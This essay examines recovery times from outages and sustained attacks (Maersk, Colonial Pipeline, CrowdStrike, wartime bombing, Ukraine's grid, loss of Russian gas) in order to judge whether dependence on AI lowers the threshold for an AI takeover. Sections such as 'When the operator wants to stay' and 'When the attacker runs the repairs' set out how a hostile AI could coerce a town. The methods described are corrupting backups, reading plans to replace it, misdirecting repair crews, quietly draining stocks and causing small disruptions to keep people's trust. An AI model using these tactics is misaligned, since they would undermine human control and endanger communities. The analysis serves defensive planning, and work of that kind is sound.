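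The filling stations also recovered more slowly than the pipeline. More than 70 percent of North Carolina's stations were out of fuel at the worst point, and 47 percent still were on May 18, the day after Colonial reported normal operations, according to ABC11's *Fuel outages at NC gas stations continue to fall* (2021).

Blount agreed on the first evening to negotiate with DarkSide, and Colonial paid $4.4 million the next day. The company didn't yet know how much of its network the attackers had damaged, and finding out took days. It turned out to have good backups, and the decryption key it had bought worked imperfectly. A month later, the company was still restoring seven of its finance systems.

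Blount paid the ransom without knowing how long it would take to replace the system, because he feared what a long shutdown would do to airports and ambulances. This counts against the skeptics' case, since it suggests that people who depend on a system may make concessions well before they run out of supplies. But DarkSide gained no lasting control over the pipeline, and in June the Department of Justice seized 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid. The seized bitcoins were worth only $2.3 million by then because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

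### CrowdStrike and Delta

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this was too late for most of the crashed machines. The software loads while Windows is starting, so a machine would restart, load the same bad file and crash again, usually before it could download a correction. Somebody had to start each of these machines in safe mode, which loads only the basic parts of Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire explains. Many companies encrypt their disks, and their technicians also had to type in a 48-digit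 recovery key. Some companies had stored the keys on servers that had crashed as well.

If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 53,000 people a full working week. The machines belonged to many organizations, most of which had technicians nearby, so no single company had to do all the work. Within a week more than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online, according to The Star's *CrowdStrike’s CEO says 97% of sensors hit by outage back online* (2024). By July 29 the figure was about 99 percent, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) notes that the number of sensors online normally varies by about one percent from week to week. These percentages compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update, so they may include machines that never crashed. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest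 American companies about $5.4 billion.

Repairing the computers didn't always restore service right away. By Monday, July 22, the other big U.S. airlines were close to normal, but Delta canceled more than a thousand flights that day and didn't recover until about Thursday. It canceled about 7,000 flights in all. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, put the cost at $500 million, CRN reported in *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*.

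Delta relied heavily on Windows and CrowdStrike, and its CEO, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The bigger problem was the software that matches crews to flights. While it was down, planes and crews ended up in the wrong cities, and pilots reached the legal limits on their working hours. When the software came back, it couldn't process so many changes at once. Further cancellations stranded more crews and created more changes, so the backlog kept growing.

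Delta and its suppliers disagreed about whose fault this was. A lawyer for Microsoft wrote that Delta had turned down offers of free help and apparently hadn't modernized its systems as much as its rivals had. Delta replied that it had spent billions of dollars on technology, and that October it sued CrowdStrike. Whoever was at fault, airlines hit by the same outage recovered at very different speeds, so a single estimate of recovery time would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

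### Clouds and chatbots

Many companies no longer own the servers they depend on. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing business disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and many other services. Two automated programs that maintain a kind of internet address book had interfered with each other and left a blank entry for an important database in northern Virginia, so other systems could no longer find it.

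Amazon's engineers corrected the entry by hand in under three hours. Full recovery took about 15 hours because the system that assigns work to physical servers had collapsed under the backlog. Amazon later acknowledged that it had no established procedure for this situation, so its engineers had to work one out carefully as they went. Customers could do little but wait unless they had already arranged to run their services from another region or another company's cloud. Their own staff couldn't fix the problem on site, the way a hospital's technicians could after the CrowdStrike update.

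AI providers have had outages too. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT was unreliable for most of the day after a routine update disconnected many of the servers it ran on. At worst, about a third of requests failed. For most people this was a nuisance, but they didn't depend on ChatGPT, because they could try again, open a rival's chatbot or do the work themselves.

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks, a longer interruption that gives some idea of how people adapt. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around such blocks. Their later analysis found more mixed effects, with some less experienced programmers doing better without ChatGPT. But programmers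 in 2023 had written code without AI only months earlier, whereas by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Rival chatbots are also less dependable as fallbacks than they seem, because they can fail together. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down within a few hours of each other. The news site TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, blocked many people from both ChatGPT and Claude. The models still worked, but both companies relied on Cloudflare to connect them to their customers. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours and full service in about six.

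A more alarming series of outages came a year later, between November 11 and 17, 2026. It hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. AI contributed indirectly, because organizations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can cause new failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching.

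### Why some recoveries were quicker

| Failure | What people used meanwhile | Time to substantial recovery | Time to near-normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Manual processing, personal phones | About 10 days | 2 weeks, or 3 months for all systems |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Some manual operation, trucks, stored fuel | 5 to 6 days | 10 days, longer at filling stations |
| CrowdStrike customers, 2024 | Manual work, unaffected computers | Hours to days | About a week |
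| Delta, 2024 | Manual rescheduling | Several days | About 6 days |
| Amazon's cloud, 2025 | Other regions or clouds, if ready | About 3 hours for the first fault | About 15 hours |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | Retrying, rival chatbots, unaided work | Partial service throughout | Most of a day |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Mostly waiting | About 3 hours | About 6 hours |

Recovery took hours or days when the data had survived and weeks or months when it hadn't. Amazon, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike's customers had to correct a fault in systems that were otherwise intact. Maersk had to rebuild, but NotPetya hadn't damaged its Linux machines, mainframes or main data storage, so most of its records survived, though the company couldn't reach them at first. Powell said that recovering the directory alone had taken nine days and that a company should aim for 24 hours, mainly by keeping copies offline.

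Maersk and Colonial could also fall back on people who knew how to work without computers. How much this helped depended on the job. Maersk moved 80 percent of its containers manually, but Colonial managed only about a tenth of its usual deliveries. Both companies expected this fallback to weaken. Blount told the senators that many of the people who used to run pipelines manually had retired, and that Colonial had relied on "that last bit of that generation". Snabe said that human resilience would no longer be enough to overcome an attack once documents were all digital and ships sailed themselves.

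Recoveries were also quick because most of the world's computers and engineers were unaffected. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help CrowdStrike's customers and worked with its competitors Amazon and Google. Maersk used 10,000 outsiders. If ten companies of its size had needed the same help that week, they would have had to find 100,000. When Banks called Microsoft's chief executive for help, he learned that other victims had already called. Recovery also depended on communications that still worked. Maersk's staff organized much of theirs on WhatsApp, which ran on their own phones and another company's servers. But messaging apps can fail too, and Signal went down during the Amazon outage in 2025.

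Knowing what went wrong also helps recovery. CrowdStrike found its mistake within about an hour, and technicians everywhere could then follow the same instructions. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a huge attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time. The cause was a configuration file that had grown too large. In November 2026, people worried that unrelated faults might be a coordinated attack. A real attack that looked like a series of ordinary faults could go unrecognized for longer.

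People also recovered quickly because they accepted less than normal service. Regulators let Colonial use staff without the full qualifications, and Maersk tracked cargo with Post-it notes. The town with the water plant might likewise cut its nine days considerably by letting a retired engineer run the pumps without a current license and telling everyone to boil their water. Skeptics can fairly say that planners in normal times tend to overestimate how long replacement takes, because they assume people will insist on doing everything properly.

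### When the operator wants to stay

In all of these cases, whoever ran the failed system either wanted to fix it or didn't want to run it for long. CrowdStrike's engineers worked around the clock to undo their mistake, and DarkSide wanted money. NotPetya is the closest of these cases to what a hostile AI might do, because it was designed to destroy backups, but it was a fixed program that couldn't respond to what people did next. It didn't read the messages of Banks's team or look for the surviving copy of the directory while they rebuilt the network.

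In June 2014, an intruder got into the Amazon cloud control panel of Code Spaces, a small company that stored programmers' code, and demanded money. The company still owned the account, and within hours its staff tried to regain control by changing the passwords. But the intruder had already created other logins, noticed the attempt and started deleting files. By the time Code Spaces regained control, most of its data and backups were gone, including backups it had considered off-site, and the company closed.

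A misaligned AI system trying to keep control could interfere with a recovery in similar ways. It might corrupt backups for months before anyone needed them, or blame the failure on something harmless. If it also ran the company's email, it could read the plans for replacing it. The skeptics' best reply is that people can cut such a system off before they start rebuilding. Banks shut down Maersk's entire network on the first day, which took six to eight hours, and his team then rebuilt it with clean software. Code Spaces couldn't cut off its intruder because both used the same control panel to reach the company's servers. A town is in a better position if its AI runs on equipment it can physically disconnect rather than in a distant cloud.

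Most of the victims also went back to the product that had failed. Maersk reinstalled Windows, and many companies kept using CrowdStrike. They were repairing a system they still trusted, which is usually much quicker than replacing it. A town that decided its AI was misaligned couldn't just restart it or install an earlier version, which might have the same aims. It would need software that wasn't derived from that AI, or people who could run the plant, and the times in the table don't measure how long it takes to get either. Switching suppliers for the long term is a better comparison, and companies commonly plan for that to take months or years.

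The way people responded supports the skeptics' case better. Maersk's customers helped it work around the failure, rival cloud companies shared information, and governments suspended their own rules within days. Most of this needed no advance plan. An AI system trying to frighten a country into submission would have to expect a similar response, at least at first. Wars are better evidence than faulty software updates of whether people can keep this up against an enemy that attacks repeatedly.

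### Failures nobody could write about

Lists of famous recoveries make recovery look more reliable than it is, because they tend to omit companies that fared worse, even when those cases are on record. TNT, a delivery company that NotPetya also hit, warned that some of its damage would probably be permanent. KNP, a British trucking firm whose oldest business dated to 1865, collapsed in 2023 after a ransomware attack, and about 700 people lost their jobs.

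The problem is worse for whole societies. If a digital failure had ever led to the permanent loss of human control, people would not now be debating whether one could. People looking back on their own civilization's history will always find that it has survived so far, however lucky it was. Nick Bostrom and two other researchers called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper on extinction risks. Philosophers disagree about how much it should change estimates of risk.

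Even without that effect, a short run of recoveries is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one major digital failure in a hundred were beyond recovery, a society would still recover from 20 failures in a row about 82 percent of the time. So 20 recoveries would be good evidence that societies usually recover from such failures, but almost no evidence that they would recover from the worst one in a hundred.

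If large digital failures often came close to being permanent, there should be many near misses, in which a society barely recovered, but these cases don't appear to be near misses. Maersk had only one copy of its directory left, which survived only because of a power cut, yet Banks estimated that losing that copy too would have lengthened the recovery by four weeks at most.

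## Do societies hold out when disruption is deliberate and sustained?

NotPetya struck Maersk once, and nothing attacked the company's new network while its staff were building it. An enemy with a goal can attack again. In early January 2026, saboteurs cut off the electricity in part of Berlin, and the outage was over after five days. Helmholtz's *Energy system* contrasts this with Ukraine, where Russia's repeated attacks on the grid caused recurring power cuts for many people that same winter, in temperatures below -10°C.

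The skeptics' case against the lowered-threshold thesis also depends on societies holding out under deliberate, sustained disruption. The bombing of Germany in the Second World War and Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power system are two of the best-documented tests.

### Bombing German factories

Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of the country's homes. In November 1944 the American government set up the US Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what the bombing was achieving. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, questioned nearly all the surviving leaders, and searched for records. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987) contains their summary.

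Allied bombing raids on German cities had little effect on German arms production before the autumn of 1944. Output usually dipped after a raid and recovered within a few weeks, partly because most factories stood at the edges of cities. Arms production tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942.

The Americans tried to find a weaker point. About half of Germany's ball bearings, which almost every engine and machine needs, came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. On August 17, 1943, 200 bombers badly damaged the plants, and in September they produced only 35 percent as much as before. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and didn't return for four months. The German government gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials, and he began dispersing production. Engineers redesigned equipment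 to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on their stocks. Many machine tools had survived even where the buildings had not. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its old level, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. The four-month break may have made the difference, as Speer said after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing plants would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months.

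Aircraft factories recovered similarly. In the last week of February 1944, bombers dropped more than 3,600 tons of bombs on them, yet the German air force accepted more new planes in March than it had in January. It accepted almost 40,000 that year, compared with about 15,600 in 1942. Pilots were harder to replace, and American fighters escorting the bombers shot down so many experienced ones that by spring the German air force could no longer resist effectively.

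Germany recovered well partly because its inefficient use of resources had left spare capacity to draw on later. Many factories worked only one shift, few women had taken industrial jobs, and families had plenty of clothes and household goods. Harrison and Voth, in *War of attrition*, describe how war production began to fall once civilians had nothing left to give up.

Rising output doesn't prove that bombing did little harm, because output might have risen faster without it. The historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction*, criticizes Allied interrogators for believing Speer's story of an "armaments miracle", and argues that British raids on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped the growth of arms production for months. But the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who helped run the Survey, wrote in Outlook India that even the attacks on aircraft and ball-bearing plants had been "sadly useless".

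### Oil and railways

Germany's oil production, however, did not hold out against bombing. Nearly all of the country's aviation fuel came from 13 large plants that made it synthetically, mostly from coal. Bombers began to attack them in May 1944, when the plants were producing 316,000 tons of fuel a month. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September.

The government again appointed an official with overriding powers, and he put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing and dispersing the plants. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, on May 12. Bombers hit it again on May 28. By early July it had reached 75 percent of capacity, and bombers hit it again on July 7. Leuna was raided 22 times in all and averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

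A short replacement time may not be enough when attacks are repeated. Suppose a plant needs ten days to recover from each raid. If the bombers return every 30 days, it runs two-thirds of the time. If they return every 12 days, it runs one-sixth of the time and produces only a quarter as much, even though repairs are just as fast.

Germany also had few ways to get by without the oil plants, which were too large and complicated to split up and move easily. Stocks ran out within about six months. The Romanian oil fields had been another source, but the Soviet army occupied them in August 1944. The synthetic plants also made much of the nitrogen and methanol used in explosives, so bombing them caused an ammunition shortage that few people would have predicted from a list of targets. Munitions workers eventually padded out the explosive in shells with rock salt.

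Factories that assembled finished goods were generally easier to restart, because workers could begin with whatever machines still worked. The car industry was an exception, according to German testimony from 1945 in *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022). Its highly efficient assembly lines ran through multistory buildings, so if one floor collapsed, a whole section of the line stopped. A single raid in August 1944 knocked out the Opel truck plant at Brandenburg, which never recovered. Efficient systems may be harder to repair than clumsy ones, which is a concern for a town that has used software to integrate every part of its water plant tightly.

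The attack on railways and canals did the most damage. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in August 1944, but 214,000 a week by early March 1945. Factories, power stations and locomotives ran on coal, and trains carried most of it. Dispersing the factories had protected them from attack, but it made Germany more vulnerable to attacks on its railways because parts had to travel between the scattered workshops.

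The Survey concluded that no single attack had permanently disabled an indispensable industry, and that the most serious attacks were on industries and services that many others relied on. By the beginning of 1945, the German economy was collapsing. In February and March, the German army massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet advance but lost them because they had no gasoline.

Even so, Germany did not surrender until Allied armies had occupied most of it. The Survey thought that German forces would have had to stop fighting within a few months anyway, but the armies arrived before this could be tested. According to the Survey's interviews, ordinary Germans would have voted to leave the war well before it ended. But they lived in a police state, and most kept going to work.

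### Ukraine's power grid

Russia has tried to do to Ukraine's electricity system what the Allies did to German oil. It attacked Ukrainian energy infrastructure 4,500 times in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to Ukrainian government figures cited in the International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience*. Households went without power for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year.

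In 2024 Ukraine lost nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what the country uses at its winter peak. Crews repaired enough for it to become a net exporter of electricity again from the middle of 2025, according to Green Deal Ukraïna, a research project on the country's energy policy. Russia attacked heavily again that October. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026) estimates that over the following winter Russia damaged or destroyed about another nine gigawatts, more than half of the capacity available beforehand. The two losses probably include some of the same plants, since Russia often bombs equipment after crews have repaired it.

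In mid-January 2026, Ukraine needed 18 gigawatts of electricity, but its grid could supply only about 11. Some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day. The grid did not collapse that winter, though Hobhouse (2026), in a study for the European Union's security research institute, thinks it was one strike away from collapse. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy reported that workers restored more than four of the nine gigawatts lost during the heating season.

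Operators also rationed the remaining electricity by cutting off neighborhoods in turn, so that most people had power for part of the day, and by restricting supplies to industry. Demand had already fallen because the war had destroyed or closed many factories. Like Germany, Ukraine has tried to spread production out. It has installed roughly 1.5 gigawatts of rooftop solar panels since the invasion, and a hospital in Zhytomyr can run its intensive care unit and operating rooms for several hours on panels and batteries. The IEA points out that small gas plants and wind turbines are harder and more expensive to attack than a few large power stations.

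Help from other countries has made a big difference to Ukraine. It connected its grid to the European one in early 2022, soon after the invasion began, and between December 2025 and February 2026 it imported 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of about 1.7 gigawatts, or nearly a quarter of January's shortfall. Foreign governments and companies have also sent spare parts. These are hard to find because much of Ukraine's equipment dates from Soviet times, and Green Deal Ukraïna notes that manufacturers take a long time to make compatible replacements. Germany had no comparable help in 1944. It had been living partly off the countries it occupied, and it lost their factories and oil as it retreated.

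By late 2026 Ukraine was again struggling to keep up with the damage. It had planned to restore 6.2 of the nine gigawatts before winter (Delo.ua, *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*). In September, its regions had completed less than half of the work they had planned to protect essential services (Helme, 2026, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system*). Crews restored power to almost 15 million customers in November, though that total probably counts some of them more than once. Russia then struck energy sites more than 40 times in the first three days of December (h.ua, 2026, *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України*). On December 2 the city of Chernihiv had no electricity, and Kyiv replaced its trams and trolleybuses with ordinary buses (h.ua, 2026, *Російські удари по енергетиці*). By December 4 most regions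 had scheduled outages around the clock (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*).

### What the attackers won

Russia's attacks on the grid do not appear to have won it a clear political concession. The blackouts of early 2026 caused no direct political crisis for Ukraine's leaders, according to *Ukraine's Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*, although officials who ignored that winter's lessons might face consequences the next winter. Popova (2026) reported in *The winter war* that in September 2026 Ukraine was offering to stop fighting along the current front line, and Russia again rejected the offer. Ukraine's aims have shrunk since 2022, since a halt there would leave Russia holding land that Ukraine had hoped to retake. But the fighting at the front and pressure from Ukraine's allies could explain this change without the blackouts.

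Some countries have given in much sooner. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940, a day after German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, though the German army was already winning on the ground. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, including its power grid, before President Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw from Kosovo. Historians still argue over why he gave in. One possible reason is that Russia stopped supporting him, which would fit with how important outside help has been in Ukraine.

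Still, Germany and Ukraine are good evidence that people don't always surrender as soon as they lose something they badly need. This matters for a takeover because *holding-out time* is partly a choice. Ukrainians have put up with conditions that a planner in 2021 might have called unbearable. The town that estimated it could last five days without water could probably last longer if the alternative was obeying the software, but only while people still had enough to drink.

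The German case also offers some support for the lowered-threshold thesis. Allied bombing failed to break the economy while it was spread across many kinds of target, but did so within about a year once it concentrated on oil and transport. AI may become as central as those two sectors were, because the same systems could schedule trains, balance the grid and order spare parts. Losing those systems might be more like losing the railways than losing the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt.

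### When the attacker runs the repairs

People in Germany and Ukraine knew who was bombing them, and the bombers had no control over the repairs. A hostile AI system that already operated the grid would be an insider, and neither case shows what an insider could do.

An insider would know where to strike. In the Second World War, Allied planners considered attacking Germany's power stations but held back, partly because they wrongly believed Germany could easily switch electricity from one region to another. The system was short of power throughout the war, and secret minutes show that German officials feared the enemy would notice. Just 45 plants held almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity. Software that balanced the German grid would have had data on the shortage, the limits on switching and the capacity of each plant.

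Russia is closer to being an insider, because it inherited detailed knowledge of Ukraine's grid from the Soviet Union. According to the IEA, it has used this knowledge to strike substations that connect important generators and are slow and expensive to repair. But Russia still has to get missiles past air defenses, and it can't tell Ukrainian engineers what to do afterward.

Those engineers may be the most important difference. The IEA thinks Ukraine's most critical capability was repairing equipment faster than Russia could destroy it, and credits companies that kept their own engineers instead of hiring contractors. The crews kept working even though Russia often strikes the same site again while they are there. Three energy workers died in an attack on Kyiv on December 2, 2026, according to h.ua's *Російські атаки пошкодили енергетику в шести областях* (2026). An AI that managed repairs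 could hinder even loyal crews by sending them to the wrong substation, ordering transformers that didn't fit, or recording a damaged line as safe. Crews would notice eventually, but each wasted trip would lengthen the replacement time.

On December 23, 2015, hackers briefly gained something like an insider's position at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They took over the controls and cut off about 225,000 customers while operators watched the cursors move on their screens. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours by working the switches by hand. The hackers had also damaged remote-control equipment, so the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months. The recovery supports the skeptics, but it was possible because the substations still had manual switches and the companies still had people who knew how to use them.

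An insider can also make a more tempting offer than an outside attacker can. Russia can promise to stop bombing, but Ukraine would still have to rebuild its power stations. Software that had only switched off the pumps could restore the water as soon as the council agreed to its terms, much as the Ulster strikers could restore electricity in 1974. People who would resist for years against an enemy who had destroyed their homes might still accept a small demand if that would end the disruption the same day.

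But people can sometimes remove an insider, whereas Ukraine can't stop Russia from launching another drone. Germany's oil plants failed because the bombers kept coming back, and a hostile AI could repeat its attacks only while it had access. The software at the water plant might therefore do better to cause only small problems and let the town keep trusting it to fix them.

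## Would there be enough time to adapt?

A hostile AI system at a water plant can cause trouble only until the town can lock it out and manage without it. If the town can hold out for longer than it takes to replace the system, the council can refuse the system's demands and wait.

Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis expect people to keep finding substitutes in time, as they did in most past outages. Defenders expect that as dependence grows, people will run out of supplies before they find substitutes. As engineers retire, finding a substitute takes longer, and companies may also use AI to get by with smaller stocks, which would run out sooner. A region could become vulnerable this way without anyone noticing, because the water would keep running every day.

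### An example with numbers

Suppose AI runs a region's water supply, and people can get by on 60 percent of the normal amount. The region has stored enough treated water to supply that much for five days. When the AI stops, workers start running the plants by hand. If they begin at 40 percent of normal output and gain 5 percentage points a day, they reach 60 percent on day four. If their skills have faded, so that they begin at 20 percent and gain only 2 points a day, they need twenty days.

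Twenty days is less hopeless than it looks with five days of stocks. The workers supply some water from the start, so the region draws on storage only for the rest, and the stocks would last longer than five days.

| Manual output at the start | Gain per day | Days to reach 60% | Stocks used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 points | 4 | 0.8 days' worth |
| 40% | 2 points | 10 | 1.8 days' worth |
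| 20% | 5 points | 8 | 3 days' worth |
| 20% | 2 points | 20 | 7 days' worth |

With five days of stocks, the region can survive a poor start or slow progress, but not both. In the worst case, the stocks run out on the tenth day, when manual output is only 38 percent. Two more days of stocks would have been enough. A modest reserve can therefore make up for a long replacement time, as long as people can supply part of the service right away.

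### Europe without Russian gas

A rich economy can adapt when a supplier cuts it off, as Europe did when it lost Russian gas in 2022. Germany had been getting more than half of its gas from Russia and had no terminals for importing liquefied gas by ship. That March, the head of the chemical company BASF warned that giving up Russian gas could destroy the whole economy.

*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that losing all Russian energy would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

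The forecasts differed largely over how easily companies could use something else instead of gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, illustrate this with a simple formula in which gas accounts for 1 percent of what the economy uses. If companies can't replace gas at all, losing 20 percent of it reduces output by 20 percent, because the workers and machines that needed the missing gas have nothing to do. If companies can replace gas even slightly, output falls by only 2.7 percent. For that case, the formula works out as

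output = (0.01 × g^(−19) + 0.99)^(−1/19)

where g is the fraction of the gas that remains and normal output is 1. But the same formula gives a loss of about 36 percent if half the gas disappears, and a total loss if all of it does. A little flexibility protects an economy much better against a moderate shortage than against a complete one. The same may be true of AI, so a fallback that supplies even part of a service could prevent a lot of harm.

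Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it on August 31. The missing gas equaled 41 percent of Germany's usual consumption. Norway, the United States and other countries supplied more gas, partly through terminals in the Netherlands. Germans also used about 20 percent less gas than usual from July to March. The winter was about as cold as normal, so mild weather explains little of the saving.

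Germany's economy grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, then shrank by 0.4 percent and 0.1 percent in the two winter quarters. Energy-intensive industries cut production by close to 20 percent, but most other manufacturers kept producing. Ammonia takes a lot of gas to make, so BASF made much less of it in Germany and got it from its plants abroad and other foreign suppliers instead.

Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. Nobody knows exactly how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas, but for the most pessimistic forecasts to be right, it would have had to grow by around 12 percent with it, far more than is plausible. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast held up, but thinks good policy was essential. Germany paid households a sum based on their past gas use and let the price of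 additional gas stay high, so people still saved money by turning down the heating.

Months of warning also helped. At least one glassmaker switched a furnace from gas to oil, which can't be done overnight. Germany kept buying Russian gas through the summer and finished the winter with its storage about 65 percent full. Moll and colleagues calculate that storage would still have ended the winter 25 percent full if the Russian gas had stopped on April 1. But an April cut-off would have given people about half a year before the next heating season. Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, so the calculation doesn't show that they could have coped with a sudden stop in January.

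Some of what happened supports the view that there would be too little time to adapt. In the summer of 2021, well before it invaded Ukraine, Russia began withholding almost 20 percent of the gas it usually sent to Europe by pipeline. Its state gas company, Gazprom, also kept Germany's largest storage site nearly empty. Few people noticed, and commentators suggested technical, commercial and legal reasons for the shortfall. An AI system that managed a town's supplies could run them down in the same way before it made any demands.

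Moll and colleagues also think Germany's leaders probably overestimated how much they needed Russia and were more cautious toward it than necessary. Whether a threat works depends on how long officials *believe* they would need to find a substitute. A town that could replace its software in three days might still give in if its council expected the change to take three weeks.

AI would probably be harder to replace than gas. Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas, while a new provider's model would need testing before it could run a water plant. The Germans also still had all the skills they needed.

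### Do people lose skills they no longer use?

In the worked example, fading skills reduce both how much people can produce on the first day and how quickly they improve. Some of the best-known evidence of fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers began using AI that points out possible growths on the screen. Researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after this change. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 afterward.

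Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. It would be a large drop for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. However, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the two periods differed in several ways, and that adjusting for these differences may not have fully removed their effect. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how many growths they find.

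A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then down to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better or worse than when they started.

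The Norwegian trial didn't count the smallest polyps, so it could have missed a decline in detecting them. Still, its findings make the Polish result seem less likely to hold generally. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an older study in which 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic simulator tests of whether they understood what was happening to the plane. Their ability to handle the controls had held up well. If water plants are similar, a former operator might remember how to open a valve but have trouble working out which one to open.

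Research on programmers has mostly looked at how they learn. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and gave some of them access to AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the developers with access scored 17 percent lower than the others on a later test without AI, and AI hadn't saved them a significant amount of time. Those who had let AI do the work scored lowest.

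AI doesn't always hurt learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which people who studied with AI did better on a later test taken without it, and kept most of the gain for at least a week. The benefit went mainly to people who asked the AI to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once the AI was taken away.

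*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to imitating an outage, because participants lost the AI without warning. In the better controlled of its two experiments on fractions, people who had been using GPT-5 solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may come from existing differences between the two groups.

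These effects are mostly modest, and a fifteen-minute session says little about what happens over ten years. None of the experiments followed people who had completely stopped doing a job, which is what defenders of the thesis worry about most. Park and colleagues tried to describe this longer process with a mathematical model:

change in skill = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the fraction of their work they leave to AI. The first term is learning, at a speed set by α, and the second is forgetting, at a speed set by β. If someone stops using AI altogether, D is 0 and only the learning term remains. A person whose skill has fallen to 0.05 then relearns less than a quarter as fast as someone at 0.4. If this model is right, a region that let its skills fade could end up in the last row of the table, with both a poor start and slow progress.

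But the slow relearning comes from an assumption in the model. Psychologists have known since the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. The model also matches the studies of doctors and pilots partly because Park and colleagues chose a separate rate of forgetting to fit each study. Their more practical suggestion is that people do 20 percent of their work without AI, which preserves most of their skill in the model. The exact percentage is uncertain, but regular practice would probably help even if the model is wrong.

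### Reserves and rehearsals

Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Countries can't stockpile an AI's decisions, because nobody can decide today which pumps to run next month. But they can store the water, fuel and medicine that AI helps supply, and keep older software and trained people ready to take over.

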